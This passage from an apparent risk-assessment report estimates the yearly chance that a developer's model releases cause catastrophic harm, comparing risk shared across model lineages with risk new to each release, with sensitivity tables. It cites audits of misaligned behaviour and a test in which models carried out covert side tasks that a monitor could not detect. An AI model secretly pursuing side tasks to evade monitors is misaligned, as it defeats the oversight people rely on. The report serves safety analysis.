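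In this example, the lineages contribute about 0.8 percentage points of the total and the releases about 0.6. With more than 16 releases a year, the small new risks from each release would together exceed the risk from the two lineages.

The calculation still assumes that the two lineages are independent. If they shared their entire 0.4 percent risk, the total would fall to 1.0 percent.

### Adding older and unreleased models

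The eight older models' record of harmless use lowers their risk but may not remove it. Suppose they come from one earlier lineage, had the same risks at launch as the newer models, and have a record that rules out four-fifths of that risk. The remaining risk, 0.08 percent for the lineage and 0.01 percent for each model, raises the total from 1.4 to 1.5 percent. If their record had ruled out none of it, the total would be 2.2 percent.

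An unreleased model like Anthropic's "Model 2" could add more risk than all eight older models combined. If the simplified developer had one such model with its own pretraining run, it would add a full 0.45 percentage points and raise the total to 1.8 percent. Including the older models as well, at a fifth of their original risk, would bring the total to 2.0 percent.

### Counting hours instead

The totals so far assume heavy use. For the total based on use, each of the twelve releases runs for 5 million instance-hours, or 60 million in all. That equals about 6,850 copies running around the clock for a year. A dangerous model has a one in 10 million chance of doing catastrophic harm each hour, and a flaw that first appears in one release doesn't carry over to the next.

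A flaw shared by a lineage then has 30 million hours in which to cause harm, and a 95 percent chance of causing it. A flaw in only one release has 5 million hours and a 39 percent chance. Multiplying these chances by the version risks gives about 0.38 percent per lineage and 0.02 percent per release, for a total of 1.0 percent. That is lower than the 1.4 percent under heavy use, mostly because many of the new flaws don't have enough time to cause harm.

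Applying the first hour's hazard independently to all 60 million hours would give a total of 2.7 percent. At a use risk of one in a million per hour, the correct total is 1.4 percent, but treating the hours as independent gives 24 percent. At one in 100 million, the two totals are close, at 0.24 and 0.27 percent.

### Changing the shared fraction

In the main calculation, 89 percent of each release's risk comes from its lineage. In the following totals, each release's risk stays at 0.45 percent, and only the portion shared across its lineage changes.

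| Share of each release's risk that comes from its lineage | Total for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3% |
| 25% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 2.0% |
| 89% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 0.90% |

The total therefore varies almost sixfold even if everyone agrees on the number of releases and the risk of each. Anthropic's assessments contain some relevant evidence, but not enough to choose a row. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that its alignment was broadly similar to that of Opus 4.7, and Anthropic found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. These findings are consistent with a high shared fraction. But independently trained models can also behave similarly in tests, so similar results don't prove that the models would share a hidden flaw.

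Other releases differed more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. In an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5.

Models can differ much more in tests of what they are able to do. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports a test of covert side tasks in which the monitor couldn't read the models' reasoning. Haiku 5.5, which often declined to try, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, and Opus 5.5 succeeded in 49 percent. This suggests that giving every release the same 0.05 percent is unrealistic.

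If eleven releases add 0.01 percent each and one adds 0.49 percent, the total is still 1.4 percent, but leaving out that one release would lower it to 0.9 percent.

### Which input matters most

The next comparison starts from the main total of 1.4 percent and changes one input at a time. It halves or doubles each count, and multiplies or divides each risk by ten because nobody knows the risks even to within a factor of ten.

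| Input | Total with the lower value | Total with the higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per lineage: 0.04% or 4% | 0.68% | 8.4% |
| New risk per release: 0.005% or 0.5% | 0.86% | 6.6% |
| Number of lineages: 1 or 4 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Number of releases: 6 or 12 × 2 | 1.1% | 2.0% |

The total is most sensitive to the risk per lineage, rising about twelvefold between the lower and higher values for that risk. If the estimates of both kinds of risk were off by a factor of ten in the same direction, the total could be as low as 0.14 percent or as high as 13 percent, and no choice of unit would remove that uncertainty.

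If the risk of a single release is fixed, the shared fraction affects the total most. The exact number of releases matters much less once the calculation separates shared risk from new risk. Counting Anthropic's 16 names for 2026 instead of its 12 publicly available sets of weights adds almost no new weights, and it would raise the total only from 1.4 to 1.6 percent. With a flat 0.5 percent risk for each item counted, the same change would raise the total from 5.8 to 7.7 percent.
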